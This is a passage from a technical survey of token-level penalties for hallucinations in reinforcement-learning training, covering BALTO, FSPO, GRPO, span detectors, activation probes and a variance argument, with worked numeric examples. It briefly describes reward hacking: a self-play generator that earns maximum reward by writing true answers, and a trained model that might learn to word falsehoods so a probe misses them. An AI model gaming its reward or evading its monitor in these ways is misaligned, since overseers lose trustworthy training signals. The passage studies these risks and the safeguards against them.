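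Li and colleagues use a model to rewrite flawed responses, and it double-checks each reported error first, but BALTO labels tokens from the first verdict. A trainer could add a similar check for rejected claims only. If the check removed half the false alarms and kept every real error, judgment precision would rise to about 90%, and the combined figure would rise from 0.77 to 0.85. Perfect localisation would bring a smaller gain, though the extra call would take time.

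### The cost of asking for spans

Localisation itself adds very little time to training. Li and colleagues timed the verifier with and without the error_spans field on five random samples from each of their three datasets. The field increased detection time by 3.0% on average, or 0.12 seconds per sample. Computing the rewards took about 32% of each training step, so they estimate the whole step takes about 1% longer.

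Quoting the wrong words adds little compute because the verifier has already worked out what is wrong and only has to copy a few words. Extracting and checking the claims takes most of the compute. The version of GRPO that rewards the share of correct claims uses the same verification call. A trainer who already checks responses claim by claim can therefore add spans with little extra compute, while one who uses a less compute-intensive score for the whole response would first have to add claim-level verification.

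Fifteen samples give only a rough estimate of the extra time, which should be longer when responses contain many errors because the verifier has more words to copy. The timings also don't show whether asking for spans changes the verdicts. Having to name the wrong words might make the verifier more careful or more likely to report errors. An easy way to find out would be to run the verifier both ways on the human-checked samples and compare the verdicts.

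### Claims and sentences

Li and colleagues define a claim as a minimal span of text that states a checkable fact, but they prompt the verifier to extract sentences. The sentence "Total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" is a single claim, so either unit gives the same span. The difference matters a great deal for a longer sentence such as "Total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024, while operating costs fell by 3% and the company opened twelve shops in Spain", which contains three claims.

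Suppose only the revenue figure is wrong. If the verifier returns three separate claims, it can reject the first and accept the other two, but if it returns the sentence as one item, it has to reject the whole sentence. The penalty still falls only on "11.4%", but the correct statements about costs and shops get 0 instead of +1, so training does not reinforce them.

The fallback makes the difference larger. If the verifier can't isolate the wrong figure, a penalty on the revenue claim covers seven words, while a penalty on the extracted sentence covers all twenty-one. A "whole-claim penalty" may therefore cover a whole sentence, including several true statements. How often this happens depends on how the verifier divides long sentences. A trainer could avoid it by telling the verifier to return each fact separately and copy only the words that state it.

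### No field for an error that cannot be isolated

The output format has no field for the verifier to report that it cannot isolate an error. The instructions reserve an empty error_spans list for cases with no error. For every incorrect item, the verifier must mark a minimal segment and avoid marking whole sentences.

These instructions work against the fallback. If a lawsuit is entirely invented, a verifier that follows them might still quote only the name of the court or the sum in dispute. BALTO would then penalise only those words and leave the rest of the invention at 0. The output would look the same as it would for a real lawsuit with one wrong detail.

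The fallback could still apply if the verifier didn't follow the prompt and left the list empty, or if BALTO treated a quotation that it couldn't find in the response as a failure to isolate the error. In the second case, the verifier might have identified the right words but miscopied them. Li and colleagues name a code repository, which may show what triggers the fallback. Their paper doesn't report how often it applies, so we can't tell from their results how much of BALTO's training relied on precise penalties and how much on whole-claim ones.

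A trainer could add a yes-or-no field for whether a smaller error exists, drop the instruction to avoid whole sentences, and record failed text searches separately. The results would then show whether the verifier found no smaller error or the program failed to find the quoted words.

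## Detectors, probes and other ways to find the wrong words

BALTO's verifier is a general-purpose model that follows a prompt. A trainer could instead use a smaller model trained to mark errors, or read signs of an error from a model's internal activations. A trainer could also compare a model's predictions with and without the evidence, or correct the claim and see which words changed. Researchers developed most of these methods to flag errors for readers or to train models on other tasks, so there is little direct evidence of how well they would guide penalties in factuality training.

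### Training a model to mark errors

Su and colleagues' detector, RL4HS, reads a source document and a response, reasons about whether they agree, and lists the unsupported phrases. A program then searches the response for each phrase, much as BALTO does. Before training, reasoning gave a 7-billion-parameter model no advantage on a single attempt. But when Su and colleagues kept the best of several attempts, the model did much better with reasoning than without it. Reinforcement learning can make such good attempts more common, so they trained the model with GRPO on *RAGTruth*.

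The reward is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Su and colleagues calculate both by comparing the characters the model marked with those the annotators marked.

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Suppose the annotators marked only "11.4%" in "Total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024":

| What the model marks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
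| by 11.4% | 63% | 100% | 77% |
| The whole claim | 13% | 100% | 23% |
| 2024 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing | undefined | 0% | 0% |

If the response contains no errors, the model gets a reward of 1 for an empty list and 0 for marking anything. This gives the model too strong an incentive to return an empty list. Suppose the model checks two responses, one clean and one containing the revenue error, and makes eight attempts at each. For each response, it marks nothing in four of the attempts.

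On the clean response, the four empty lists get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. On the flawed response, suppose the other four attempts mark "by 11.4%", the whole claim, "2024" and "Total". Their rewards are 0.77, 0.23, 0 and 0, and their advantages average +0.49, while the four empty lists get −0.49 each. Because an empty list gains more on the clean response than it loses on the flawed one, training favours marking nothing. Su and colleagues saw this with ordinary GRPO, where precision stayed high while recall gradually fell.

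Lowering the reward for a correct empty list wouldn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 0.5 and 0 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. Su and colleagues' correction, Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), halves the advantages on clean responses after that division. In the example, they become +0.5 and −0.5, which almost exactly balances the flawed response. For the 7-billion-parameter model, CAPO raised recall from 47.3% to 51.2% and lowered precision from 64.9% to 62.9%. F1 rose from 54.2% to 55.9%, compared with 50.1% for a model of the same size that learned to copy the annotations without reasoning.

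### Hints from a teacher

On a hard response, all eight attempts may score zero, which gives GRPO no training signal. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds a larger teacher model with access to the correct spans. When an attempt scores below 0.6, the teacher may point out the first faulty step in the reasoning and ask a leading question, but it must not reveal the answer. The detector then tries again, up to a limit of six attempts. Each extra attempt reduces the reward, to limit reliance on hints. After training, the detector makes a single attempt without the teacher.

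SOPO's 4-billion-parameter detector reached an F1 of 63.3% on *RAGTruth*, compared with 60.2% for GRPO and 60.4% for CAPO in the same experiment and from the same starting model. When the teacher could reveal the facts, the detector did better early in training but scored 61.7% on the test set. Dong and colleagues repeated the tests ten times and found similar gaps, but they trained each model only once, so another training run might give a different margin.

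Their comparison also weakens the case for CAPO, which raised recall from 55.1% to 58.7% but lowered precision by slightly more, from 66.4% to 62.2%. Dong and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds that rescaling advantages after standardisation can stop them from summing to zero within a group, which biases training. This doesn't seem to apply to CAPO as Su and colleagues describe it. Their scaling factor depends on whether the response being examined is clean, so it is the same for every attempt in the group and the sum stays at zero.

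### Generating harder errors

Human annotations are scarce, so *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator to write false answers for a detector to catch. Both start as copies of the same small model. The detector checks each answer ten times, and the generator gets a higher reward when the detector catches the error less often. For example, the reward is 0.7 if the detector catches the error three times. If the detector never catches it, the reward is zero, because the detector could not learn from an error it never finds.

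The generator can exploit the reward by writing a true answer, which the detector will rarely label false. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues reward the generator only if its answer omits the known correct answer or introduces a name found in neither the question nor the document. Without these checks, the generator received the maximum reward, but none of the ten answers they inspected contained a hallucination. With the full set of safeguards, nine in ten did.

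The detector is rewarded for correctly deciding whether an answer contains a hallucination. It also lists phrases, but the reward doesn't depend on whether they are the right ones. A detector that marked "2024" in the revenue claim would receive the full reward even though the error was in the revenue figure. Yang and colleagues made this choice because their small generator could not reliably label its own errors.

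They report that F1 for whole responses rose from 67.4% to 74.3% over three rounds. These scores can't be compared with the span scores above, because detecting that a response contains an error is much easier than locating the error. SOPO's detector, for instance, scores 84.8% on whole responses and 63.3% on spans. Self-play may improve the detection of false claims, but there is no evidence yet that it improves localisation.

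### Looking for support in the source

Yamada and Arase use a much smaller model, with 0.4 billion parameters, that does not generate text. They hide one token of the response at a time, and the model finds the token in the source that best fits the gap. If even the best match is poor, they treat the hidden token as hallucinated. The method gives a score for every token and points to the most relevant place in the source.

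It works far better on unsupported additions than on contradictions, finding 76% of the characters in obvious additions but only 16% of those in obvious contradictions. For example, it missed a claim that a pharmacists' association had "urged" laws that the association opposed, according to the source. Yamada and Arase attribute such misses to the similar wording around the statements in the response and the source.

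The model also scores each token without taking that token as input. If the accounts contain "revenue fell by 9.8%", that phrase is a good match for the gap after "declined by", whatever figure the response has there. If a percentage were a single token, the right figure and a wrong one would get the same score. This is a serious weakness for a trainer who mainly wants to penalise wrong names, dates and numbers.

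### How the detectors compare

The table gives F1 scores on *RAGTruth*'s span annotations. It includes LettuceDetect, which uses another 0.4-billion-parameter model to label every token of a response in a single pass, without reasoning. Su and colleagues averaged the scores for the three tasks, while Dong and colleagues pooled the characters from all tasks. Dong and colleagues recalculated the overall figures for RL4HS.

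| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Text from structured data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL4HS, 7 billion parameters | 56.4% | 50.9% | 60.4% | 56.9% |
| RL4HS, 14 billion | 54.8% | 57.6% | 62.6% | 58.3% |
| SOPO, 4 billion | 63.9% | 55.7% | 66.0% | 63.3% |
| LettuceDetect, 0.4 billion | 64.4% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 58.9% |
| Yamada and Arase, 0.4 billion | 54.8% | 40.3% | not tested | not tested |

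LettuceDetect scores slightly higher than both versions of RL4HS overall and slightly higher than SOPO on question answering, so written reasoning seems to help mainly with summaries.

If a trainer penalised the characters that SOPO marks, about a third of the penalised characters would lie outside the annotated errors, and about 40% of the annotated characters would go unpenalised. BALTO's verifier looks much better at localisation, but its figures come from a small human check that covered only claims the verifier had correctly judged false, whereas the *RAGTruth* scores also include every error that a detector missed completely.

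*RAGTruth*'s wide spans, such as the eleven-word ultrasound phrase, also affect these scores. A detector trained on them will tend to mark too much, and a higher F1 may mean only that it copies the annotators' boundaries more closely.

Single wrong details, which matter most for a precise penalty, are also still hard to detect. Dong and colleagues found that their full system of hints added little on the shortest spans, typically a wrong number or date. On responses with only one annotated span, SOPO averaged 0.584, only slightly above GRPO's 0.559. They attribute this to false alarms in the otherwise correct text.

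The studies of RL4HS, SOPO, Hallucination Self-Play and source matching evaluate them as detectors. None of the studies uses the detectors' marks to penalise the model that wrote the response.

### Reading errors from activations

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from those numbers, such as whether the model is stating something false. Because a probe needs only activations as input, it can look for errors without a source document.

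Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built two such probes for Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. The localisation probe divides a response into "entities", stretches of text that each carry one checkable claim. The classification probe estimates the probability that an entity is false. The team trained both on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, which could search the web when it judged whether the entities were true. An entity may be longer than the smallest erroneous span, so the probes do not necessarily separate a wrong figure from the claim around it.

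In validation, the classification probe gave a randomly chosen false entity a higher score than a randomly chosen true one about 94% of the time. In use, at the chosen threshold, 85% to 88% of the entities it flagged were false, but it caught only 56% to 61% of the false ones. Conditions were harder than in validation because the probe was trained on the original model's activations but applied to the trained model's, and because it used the localisation probe's boundaries instead of Gemini's. A lower threshold would catch more false entities but also flag more true ones.

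Prasad and colleagues used their probes to train a model on factual errors. When the classification probe flags an entity, the model must choose, in a separate context, whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections. The reward applies only to that follow-up text, so the flagged entity itself is not penalised.

After training, the model's responses contained 10% fewer hallucinations without follow-up corrections, and about as many claims as before. The better-known figure from this work, a 58% reduction, also includes corrections made while the model answers. Gemini labelled the data for both training and evaluation, so any systematic errors in its labels would affect both.

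The main attraction is low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on rewards for the first 300 training steps, and they estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

If a trainer used a probe to set penalties directly, the model might learn to state falsehoods in ways the probe doesn't detect. To reduce this risk, the grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model under training can't increase its reward by changing its own activations. It could still find wording that misleads the probe. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they warn that longer training might change the result.

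### Marking where an error begins

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, train classifiers to label each token as the beginning of an error, inside one, or outside any error. If "11.4%" took five tokens, the first would get "begin", the next four "inside" and the rest of the revenue claim "outside". These labels separate two adjacent errors, which right-or-wrong labels would merge.

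The first token of an error was hard to find, with F1 ranging from 0.11 to 0.35 across three small models and five types of classifier. Some of the classifiers enforced a rule that an "inside" label can't appear without a "begin" label before it. On one model, adding this rule raised precision on first tokens from 0.29 to 0.42 but lowered recall from 0.40 to 0.24.

The highest F1 for later tokens, 0.80, is weak evidence that they are easier to detect. It comes from TinyLlama, whose responses were so unreliable that 57% of all test tokens had the label "inside". A classifier that gave every token this label would score about 0.73. On answers from Mistral-7B, where errors were much rarer, the best F1 for later tokens was 0.46.

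A weak detector can also look strong when errors are rare. For SmolLM2, another of the three models, a simple probe had a 90% chance of ranking a random first token of an error above a random other token, but its F1 was only 0.35. These first tokens made up 2.4% of the text, so even a low false-alarm rate produced more false alarms than correct detections. The same caution applies to the 94% that Prasad and colleagues report, although false entities are probably less rare than these first tokens.

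Gupta and Buscaldi also apply the classifier to the activations of a second model as it reads the first model's response. The reader could match or beat the writer at finding where errors began, even when it was the smaller model. This could be useful in training, because the model being trained would not control the activations of a separate, frozen reader. Gupta and Buscaldi study only detection, and the low scores for first tokens suggest that a precise penalty based on these labels would often fall on the wrong tokens.

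### Replaying the response

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Multi-Reward-to-Token Policy Optimization (MRTPO), which looks for the tokens that depend on a verifier's information. Without generating new text, the model processes its finished response twice, once with that information in the prompt and once without it. At each token, MRTPO measures how far the model's prediction shifts between the two runs. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, scaled from 0 (no change) to 1 (the greatest possible change).

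In one example, the model writes a database query that reads from a nonexistent table called "telefone", and the database returns an error message. When MRTPO removes that message from the prompt, the prediction changes most at "telefone", so that word receives much of the penalty.

MRTPO turns the scores into weights on the advantage:

*weight of a token = (1 − β) + β × (its score ÷ the average score in the response)*

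Here β sets how much of the advantage is weighted by the scores. If β is 0.5, a token with five times the average score gets a weight of 3, and a token with a score of zero still gets 0.5. A penalty therefore applies to the whole response, but most heavily to the tokens with the highest scores.

For the revenue claim, the verifier's information might be "Revenue fell 9.8% in 2024". With that in the prompt, the model would give a high probability to a 9 after "declined by", so the first digit of "11.4%" should get a high score. But the distance can be large whether the information made the written token more likely or less likely. If the information also raised the probability of "2024", that correct word could get a high score as well.

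A trainer could fix this by comparing the probability of each written token in the two runs. The probability should fall for the first digit of the wrong figure and rise for "2024". This might also help when the true figure is 11.8%, since the shared "11." would become more likely and only the "4" less likely.

Zhai and colleagues tested MRTPO on database queries, instruction following and tool use, but not on factual errors. It raised average accuracy on database queries by 1.3 and 1.6 percentage points for two model sizes, compared with the same training without token weights. These tasks suit the method because the verifier has exact information, such as an error message or a reference query. In factuality training, someone would first have to find the passage that contradicts the claim.

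LAFaCT looks for fact-critical tokens by attribution, estimating how much each token contributes to a result. But a token can be critical to a fact without being wrong. "Revenue", "11.4%" and "2024" are all critical to the revenue claim, so a trainer would still have to work out which of them to penalise.

### Correcting the claim and comparing

A trainer could also ask a model to correct the false claim, then use a program to find which words changed. This applies the substitution test directly, but it works only if the model changes as little as possible. The table shows three accurate corrections of the revenue claim. It assumes the program keeps as many words as it can in their original order and ignores capitals and punctuation.

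| Corrected claim | Original words marked as wrong |
|---|---|
| Total revenue declined by 9.8% in 2024. | 11.4% |
| Total revenue fell by 9.8% in 2024. | declined, 11.4% |
| In 2024, the company's revenue fell 9.8%. | Total revenue declined by 11.4% |

The third correction is fine for a reader, but it would make the trainer penalise five of the claim's seven words when only one is wrong. Language models often polish text while correcting it, so the prompt has to forbid style changes. A trainer could also request several corrections and use the one that changes the fewest words.

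Correcting the claim, rather than quoting the error, lets the trainer test the result. If the verifier accepts the corrected claim, changing the marked words was enough to repair it. This test wouldn't settle which words to penalise when several repairs are possible, but it would expose a span that missed the error. An invented lawsuit would also be easy to recognise, because the only correction would be to delete the whole claim. Omissions would still be a problem, because a correction that only adds words marks nothing in the original.

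Li and colleagues' minimal corrections of flawed responses come close to this, but they don't use the differences to set penalties, so their results don't show how well the approach would work.

### Evidence, cost and confidence

A verifier can quote the error with little extra work when it checks a claim, so another method is worth using only if it finds errors that the verifier misses or provides something that a quotation can't, such as a confidence for each token that the trainer could use to adjust the penalty. Source matching and cross-model probing both provide token confidences, but source matching misses most contradictions and cross-model probing often misses where an error begins.

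| Method | Evidence needed to check a response | Cost per response | Confidence for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO's verifier | Source document | One call, which also judges the claims | No |
| RL4HS and SOPO | Source document | One written analysis, averaging about 750 tokens for SOPO | No |
| Hallucination Self-Play | Source document | One list of phrases, with or without written reasoning | No |
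| Source matching | Source document | One pass through a small model for every token | Yes |
| Probes in *Features as Rewards* | None | A small addition to running the model | One for each entity |
| Cross-model probing | None beyond what the reader model sees | One pass through the reader model | Yes |
| MRTPO | The verifier's information | Two passes for one reward, plus one for each further reward | A relevance score, which doesn't show whether the token is wrong |
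| Correcting and comparing | Source document | One rewrite for each false claim, plus any second check | Only by comparing several rewrites |

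## Turning a located error into a penalty

Once every token has a label, the trainer still has to turn the labels into advantages. Write N⁻ for the number of wrong tokens in a response and N⁺ for the number of faithful tokens, which belong to claims that the evidence supports. Li and colleagues use this rule in BALTO:

| Token | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Part of an erroneous span | −1 |
| Part of a supported claim | N⁻ ÷ N⁺ |
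| Anything else | 0 |

The positive advantage is called compensation. It exactly offsets the penalty, because the advantages in a response add up to

*N⁻ × (−1) + N⁺ × (N⁻ ÷ N⁺) = 0*

The aim is to move probability from false content to supported content without making the whole response less likely. A fixed reward for each faithful token wouldn't achieve this. If a response had 3 wrong tokens and 108 faithful ones, scoring each wrong token −1 and each faithful token +1 would give a total penalty of 3 and a total reward of 108. Training would then mostly teach the model to write more supported claims, whether or not the user needed them.

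Without positive advantages, training would only lower token probabilities. *BAPO*, a method for training on responses from older versions of a model, addresses the related problem of responses with negative advantages dominating the update and suppressing useful behaviour. BAPO adjusts the balance across many responses, whereas BALTO balances each response separately.

The weights sum to zero, but the resulting changes in probability may not, because training barely affects tokens that the model was already almost certain to write.

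### One response under two penalties

For example, a 400-token response might contain ten claims of 12 tokens each. The evidence supports nine of them, which gives 108 faithful tokens. The tenth claim is false because of three wrong tokens. The remaining 280 tokens are headings, linking phrases and other text outside the claims.

| | Precise penalty | Whole-claim penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised tokens | 3 | 12 |
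| Correct tokens among them | 0 | 9 |
| Compensation for each faithful token | 3 ÷ 108, about 0.028 | 12 ÷ 108, about 0.111 |
| Total penalty | 3 | 12 |
| Total compensation | 3 | 12 |
| Total absolute weight | 6 | 24 |

The total absolute weight is the sum of the advantages' absolute values. It is four times as large under the whole-claim penalty, so the width of the penalty affects the size of the update as well as which words it discourages.

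BALTO penalises a whole claim only when the verifier can't isolate the error. Within the same batch, such a claim can count for four times as much as one with a clearly located error, so the claims the verifier was least specific about may have the most influence on training. This difference would matter less if BALTO penalised every false claim in full, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale each update according to the recent size of the gradients, which would cancel much of a uniform increase.

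Compensation doesn't offset the penalty on the nine correct tokens either, because it goes to other claims. If the false claim begins with "total revenue" and a supported claim also mentions revenue, the word "revenue" gets −1 in the false claim and only +0.111 in the supported one.

### Clean responses and very short ones

If a response contains no error, BALTO gives all its tokens an advantage of zero. Li and colleagues chose this to avoid encouraging long responses full of safe but redundant claims. The drawback is that the model learns nothing from its error-free responses, whereas GRPO gives them a positive advantage unless every response in the group is error-free.

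BALTO also samples eight responses to each prompt, but it sets each response's advantages without comparing it with the other seven. If all eight contain errors, GRPO learns nothing from them, while BALTO can still penalise the error in each one. As the model produces more clean responses, BALTO's average update shrinks. Unlike GRPO, BALTO doesn't penalise failures more heavily as they become rarer.

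When a response contains an error but no faithful tokens, BALTO applies the penalty without compensation, so the advantages add up to a negative number. This happens, for example, when the only claim in a one-sentence answer is false.

A different problem is that training can push faithful tokens up too hard when a short response has only a few of them. In the earlier example about revenue and operating costs, the wrong figure took up five tokens, the whole revenue sentence fifteen and the supported sentence about costs seven. The precise penalty gives each faithful token 5 ÷ 7, or about +0.71. The whole-claim penalty gives each one 15 ÷ 7, or about +2.14, so training pushes each token in the sentence about costs up more than twice as hard as it pushes each token in the wrong figure down.

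Li and colleagues say that BALTO's advantages always stay between −1 and +1, but in arguing this they assume that wrong tokens are a small minority. A trainer could cap the compensation at +1, although the advantages would then no longer add up to zero.

### Dividing by the number of factual tokens

BALTO divides each response's update by its number of factual tokens, N⁻ + N⁺, then averages over the eight responses. Li and Ng, like most users of GRPO, divide by the full length of the response. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe how to combine the terms from individual tokens in GRPO-style training as an important but underexplored design choice.

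In the 400-token response, BALTO divides by 111 under the precise penalty and by 120 under the whole-claim penalty, so each penalised token's weight is −0.0090 or −0.0083 respectively. The whole-claim penalty covers 12 tokens instead of 3, which raises the total penalty from 2.7% (3 ÷ 111) to 10% (12 ÷ 120). That is an increase by a factor of 3.7, slightly less than the fourfold increase in penalised tokens.

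Dividing this way keeps headings and linking phrases from weakening the penalty, but additional supported claims do weaken it. If the response had 216 faithful tokens instead of 108, each wrong token would get −1 ÷ 219, or about −0.0046. The same mistake is therefore penalised less in a long, mostly accurate answer than in a short one.

When there are no faithful tokens, a wider penalty doesn't increase the total. Suppose the revenue claim is the entire response. The precise penalty gives each of the figure's five tokens −0.2, while the whole-claim penalty gives each of the sentence's fifteen tokens about −0.067. Both add up to −1, so widening the penalty only reduces the amount on each token of the wrong figure to a third.

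BALTO also keeps GRPO's clipping, which limits how far training pushes a token's probability and can upset the balance between penalty and compensation. Li and colleagues set the limits at 20% below and 28% above the token's probability when the model wrote the response. They split each batch of 256 into four updates, and clipping cannot affect the first because no probability has changed yet. In later updates, the wrong tokens' probabilities may fall past the lower limit while those of the faithful tokens are still under the upper one, which leaves only the compensation.

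### Penalties that depend on the group

Suppose the 400-token response is one of five flawed responses in a group of eight. GRPO then gives each of the 400 tokens an advantage of −0.77, or about −0.0019 after dividing by the length. BALTO's precise penalty of −0.0090 on a wrong token is therefore almost five times as large as GRPO's, but BALTO's total absolute weight is about fourteen times smaller. Even if the other seven responses were clean, GRPO's penalty of −2.65 would be −0.0066 per token, still smaller in magnitude than BALTO's.

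Li and Ng keep the group comparison but change the sign of some advantages. Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), first scores the whole response. The score is the average of the verdicts on its sentences, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. FSPO then calculates the response's advantage as GRPO does and flips the sign for any sentence whose verdict disagrees with it:

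| Verdict on the sentence | Response's advantage is positive | Response's advantage is negative |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports it | keep | flip to positive |
| The evidence contradicts it | flip to negative | keep |
| Neither | keep | keep |

The advantage is therefore never negative for supported sentences or positive for contradicted ones. The group comparison determines only its size, except in neutral sentences, where it also determines the sign.

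When Li and colleagues compared FSPO with BALTO, they applied the rule to claims instead of sentences and used the share of supported claims as the score. The 400-token response would score 0.9. If the other responses scored higher and its advantage was −0.77, the 108 faithful tokens would get +0.77, while the 12 tokens of the false claim and the 280 tokens outside the claims would get −0.77. If the other responses scored lower and its advantage was +0.77, those 280 tokens would get +0.77, even though the response hadn't changed.

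| Rule | 3 wrong tokens | 9 correct tokens in the false claim | 108 faithful tokens | 280 other tokens | Total absolute weight after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 0.77 |
| FSPO, response below average | −0.77 | −0.77 | +0.77 | −0.77 | 0.77 |
| FSPO, response above average | −0.77 | −0.77 | +0.77 | +0.77 | 0.77 |
| BALTO, precise | −1 | 0 | +0.028 | 0 | 0.054 |
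| BALTO, whole claim | −1 | −1 | +0.111 | 0 | 0.20 |

Unlike GRPO, FSPO does not penalise the nine supported claims. But it penalises the whole false claim, because its verdicts apply to complete sentences or claims.

The size of FSPO's penalty also depends little on how serious the error is. A false claim gets a large penalty when the response is much better or much worse than the rest of its group, and a small one when the response is close to average. If all eight responses score 0.9, every advantage is zero and the false claim gets no penalty. Li and Ng's rule leaves a zero advantage at zero, so a sentence that the evidence supports or contradicts can still have a zero advantage, contrary to what they argue. Ties should at least be less common with their more detailed scores than with rewards of 0 and 1.

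The original version also handles invented claims poorly, because Li and Ng's verifier usually labels them neutral. An invented lawsuit in a better-than-average response would therefore keep the response's positive advantage, and training would make the invention more likely. BALTO avoids this by treating unsupported claims as false.

### The variance theorem

Training is steadier when updates don't depend too heavily on which responses the model happens to sample. Li and colleagues measure this by the variance of the gradient, and prove that BALTO's can be lower than GRPO's when there are few wrong tokens. They make two assumptions about token gradients, the directions that would make each token more probable:

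1. All the token gradients in a response have the same covariance, which means that they vary by the same amount and in the same directions. Any two of them may be correlated.
2. The average correlation between pairs of tokens is not negative.

The first assumption probably favours BALTO. Its update concentrates on names, dates and figures, whose gradients are likely to vary more than those of the many predictable linking words in GRPO's update.

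The proof compares the lowest variance GRPO could have with the highest BALTO could have. Let T be the number of tokens in the response, and measure variance in multiples of the variance of a single token. GRPO gives every token the same advantage, A. Under the second assumption, correlations can't reduce the total, so the variance is at least A² × T. The average of A² across clean and flawed responses is 1, so GRPO's average variance is at least T.

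BALTO's variance is highest when every token's contribution varies in step with the others. It then equals the square of the total absolute weight, which is 2N⁻ when the response has faithful tokens. BALTO's variance can therefore be no more than 4(N⁻)², and it is lower than GRPO's whenever

*N⁻ < √T ÷ 2*

For the 400-token response, the limit is 10 tokens. The precise penalty covers 3, so BALTO's variance is at most 36, compared with at least 400 for GRPO. The whole-claim penalty covers 12, which exceeds the limit and raises the upper bound on the variance to 576. The whole-claim penalty's actual variance could still be lower than GRPO's. It would be only about 13 if the token gradients were independent, as Li and colleagues assumed in their original analysis.

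The limit of 10 also does not account for clean responses, which add nothing to this variance under BALTO because their advantages are all zero. If three responses in eight were clean and the others each had N⁻ wrong tokens, the upper limits would fall to 22.5 for the precise penalty and 360 for the whole-claim penalty, both below 400.

The theorem is harder to apply to long responses. If the share of wrong tokens stays the same, their number grows in proportion to the response's length, but the limit on that number grows only with the square root of the length. At the average share of wrong tokens in Li and colleagues' pilot study, 2.77%, a response fails the simple condition once it is longer than about 325 tokens. At the median share, 1.87%, it fails at about 715. So the theorem doesn't cover every response with a low error rate, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

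They also point out that the proof covers the raw sum of the weighted token gradients, before clipping and before division by the number of tokens. Division changes the result considerably, because GRPO divides by 400 and BALTO by only 111 or 120. The variances therefore have to be divided by the squares of those numbers:

| | GRPO, at least | BALTO precise, at most | BALTO whole claim, at most |
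|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum, ignoring clean responses | 400 | 36 | 576 |
| Raw sum, three in eight responses clean | 400 | 22.5 | 360 |
| After division, ignoring clean responses | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.040 |
| After division, three in eight responses clean | 0.0025 | 0.0018 | 0.025 |

After division, the precise penalty passes the test only when the calculation allows for clean responses, and the whole-claim penalty fails either way.

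The theorem is also limited to conditional variance, the variation among responses with the same reward and the same pattern of labels. Updates also vary because different responses have errors in different places, and the proof does not bound this variation. Li and colleagues describe the result as motivation for their method "rather than a tight guarantee for the implemented optimizer". In their training runs on *RAGTruth*, BALTO's gradients were much smaller and less spread out than those of the response-level methods.

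Lower variance isn't always an improvement, though. Halving every advantage would cut the variance to a quarter without improving the direction of the update. Some of the variance reduction the theorem shows for BALTO comes from its small total weight.

### Keeping the total penalty fixed

In the example, the whole-claim penalty covers more tokens than the precise penalty and also has a larger total, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. A trainer could separate these effects by spreading the precise penalty's total of 3 over all 12 tokens of the false claim, giving each −0.25. Li and colleagues did not test this variant.

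| | Precise | Whole claim | Whole claim, same total as precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each penalised token | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Penalty on the 3 wrong tokens | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Penalty on the 9 correct tokens | 0 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Compensation for each faithful token | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.028 |
| Total absolute weight | 6 | 24 | 6 |

With the equal-total variant, a claim no longer counts for more because the verifier failed to narrow down the error. The correct words also get a much smaller penalty than under the ordinary whole-claim rule. But training pushes against the wrong words only a quarter as hard, so the model may take longer to stop producing them.

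The variance of the variant has the same upper limit as that of the precise penalty, 36, because the limit depends only on the total absolute weight. The variant therefore passes the theorem's test even though three quarters of its penalty falls on correct words. The theorem supports keeping total penalties small, but a trainer can't use it to check whether those penalties fall on the right words.

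The opposite variant would penalise only the three wrong tokens but raise the total penalty to 12, or −4 each. A trainer could test all four versions with the same divisor to find out whether any harm from whole-claim penalties comes from discouraging correct words, from making larger updates, or from both.

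## What penalising correct words costs in experiments

Li and colleagues compared the precise and whole-claim penalties directly, but with only one model and one dataset. The whole-claim penalty made the model less accurate as well as less informative. Two earlier methods, RLFH and Mask-DPO, provide evidence about larger units of text, such as whole sentences.

### BALTO against other training methods

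Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B separately on ConFiQA, RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. Their faithfulness score is the share of responses in which the evaluating model found no false claim. Their informativeness score is the share of responses with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response to the same prompt. The Q-Score multiplies the two, so a model that avoids errors by making very few claims gets a low score.

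The table shows faithfulness, informativeness and Q-Score, in that order, for Qwen3-8B. All figures are percentages.

| Method | FinLLM-Eval | RAGTruth | ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.6 / 100 / 34.6 | 40.4 / 100 / 40.4 | 68.2 / 100 / 68.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.1 / 70.7 / 34.0 | 56.2 / 66.7 / 37.5 | 71.2 / 68.0 / 48.4 |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 41.4 / 60.2 / 24.9 | 52.4 / 11.6 / 6.1 | 72.8 / 84.0 / 61.2 |
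| GRPO, reward of 0 or 1 | 90.2 / 39.1 / 35.3 | 89.8 / 55.6 / 49.9 | 92.8 / 93.5 / 86.8 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 91.7 / 51.1 / 46.9 | 92.0 / 73.8 / 67.9 | 94.5 / 95.2 / 90.0 |
| FSPO | 59.4 / 82.0 / 48.7 | 73.1 / 84.9 / 62.1 | 94.8 / 97.3 / 92.2 |
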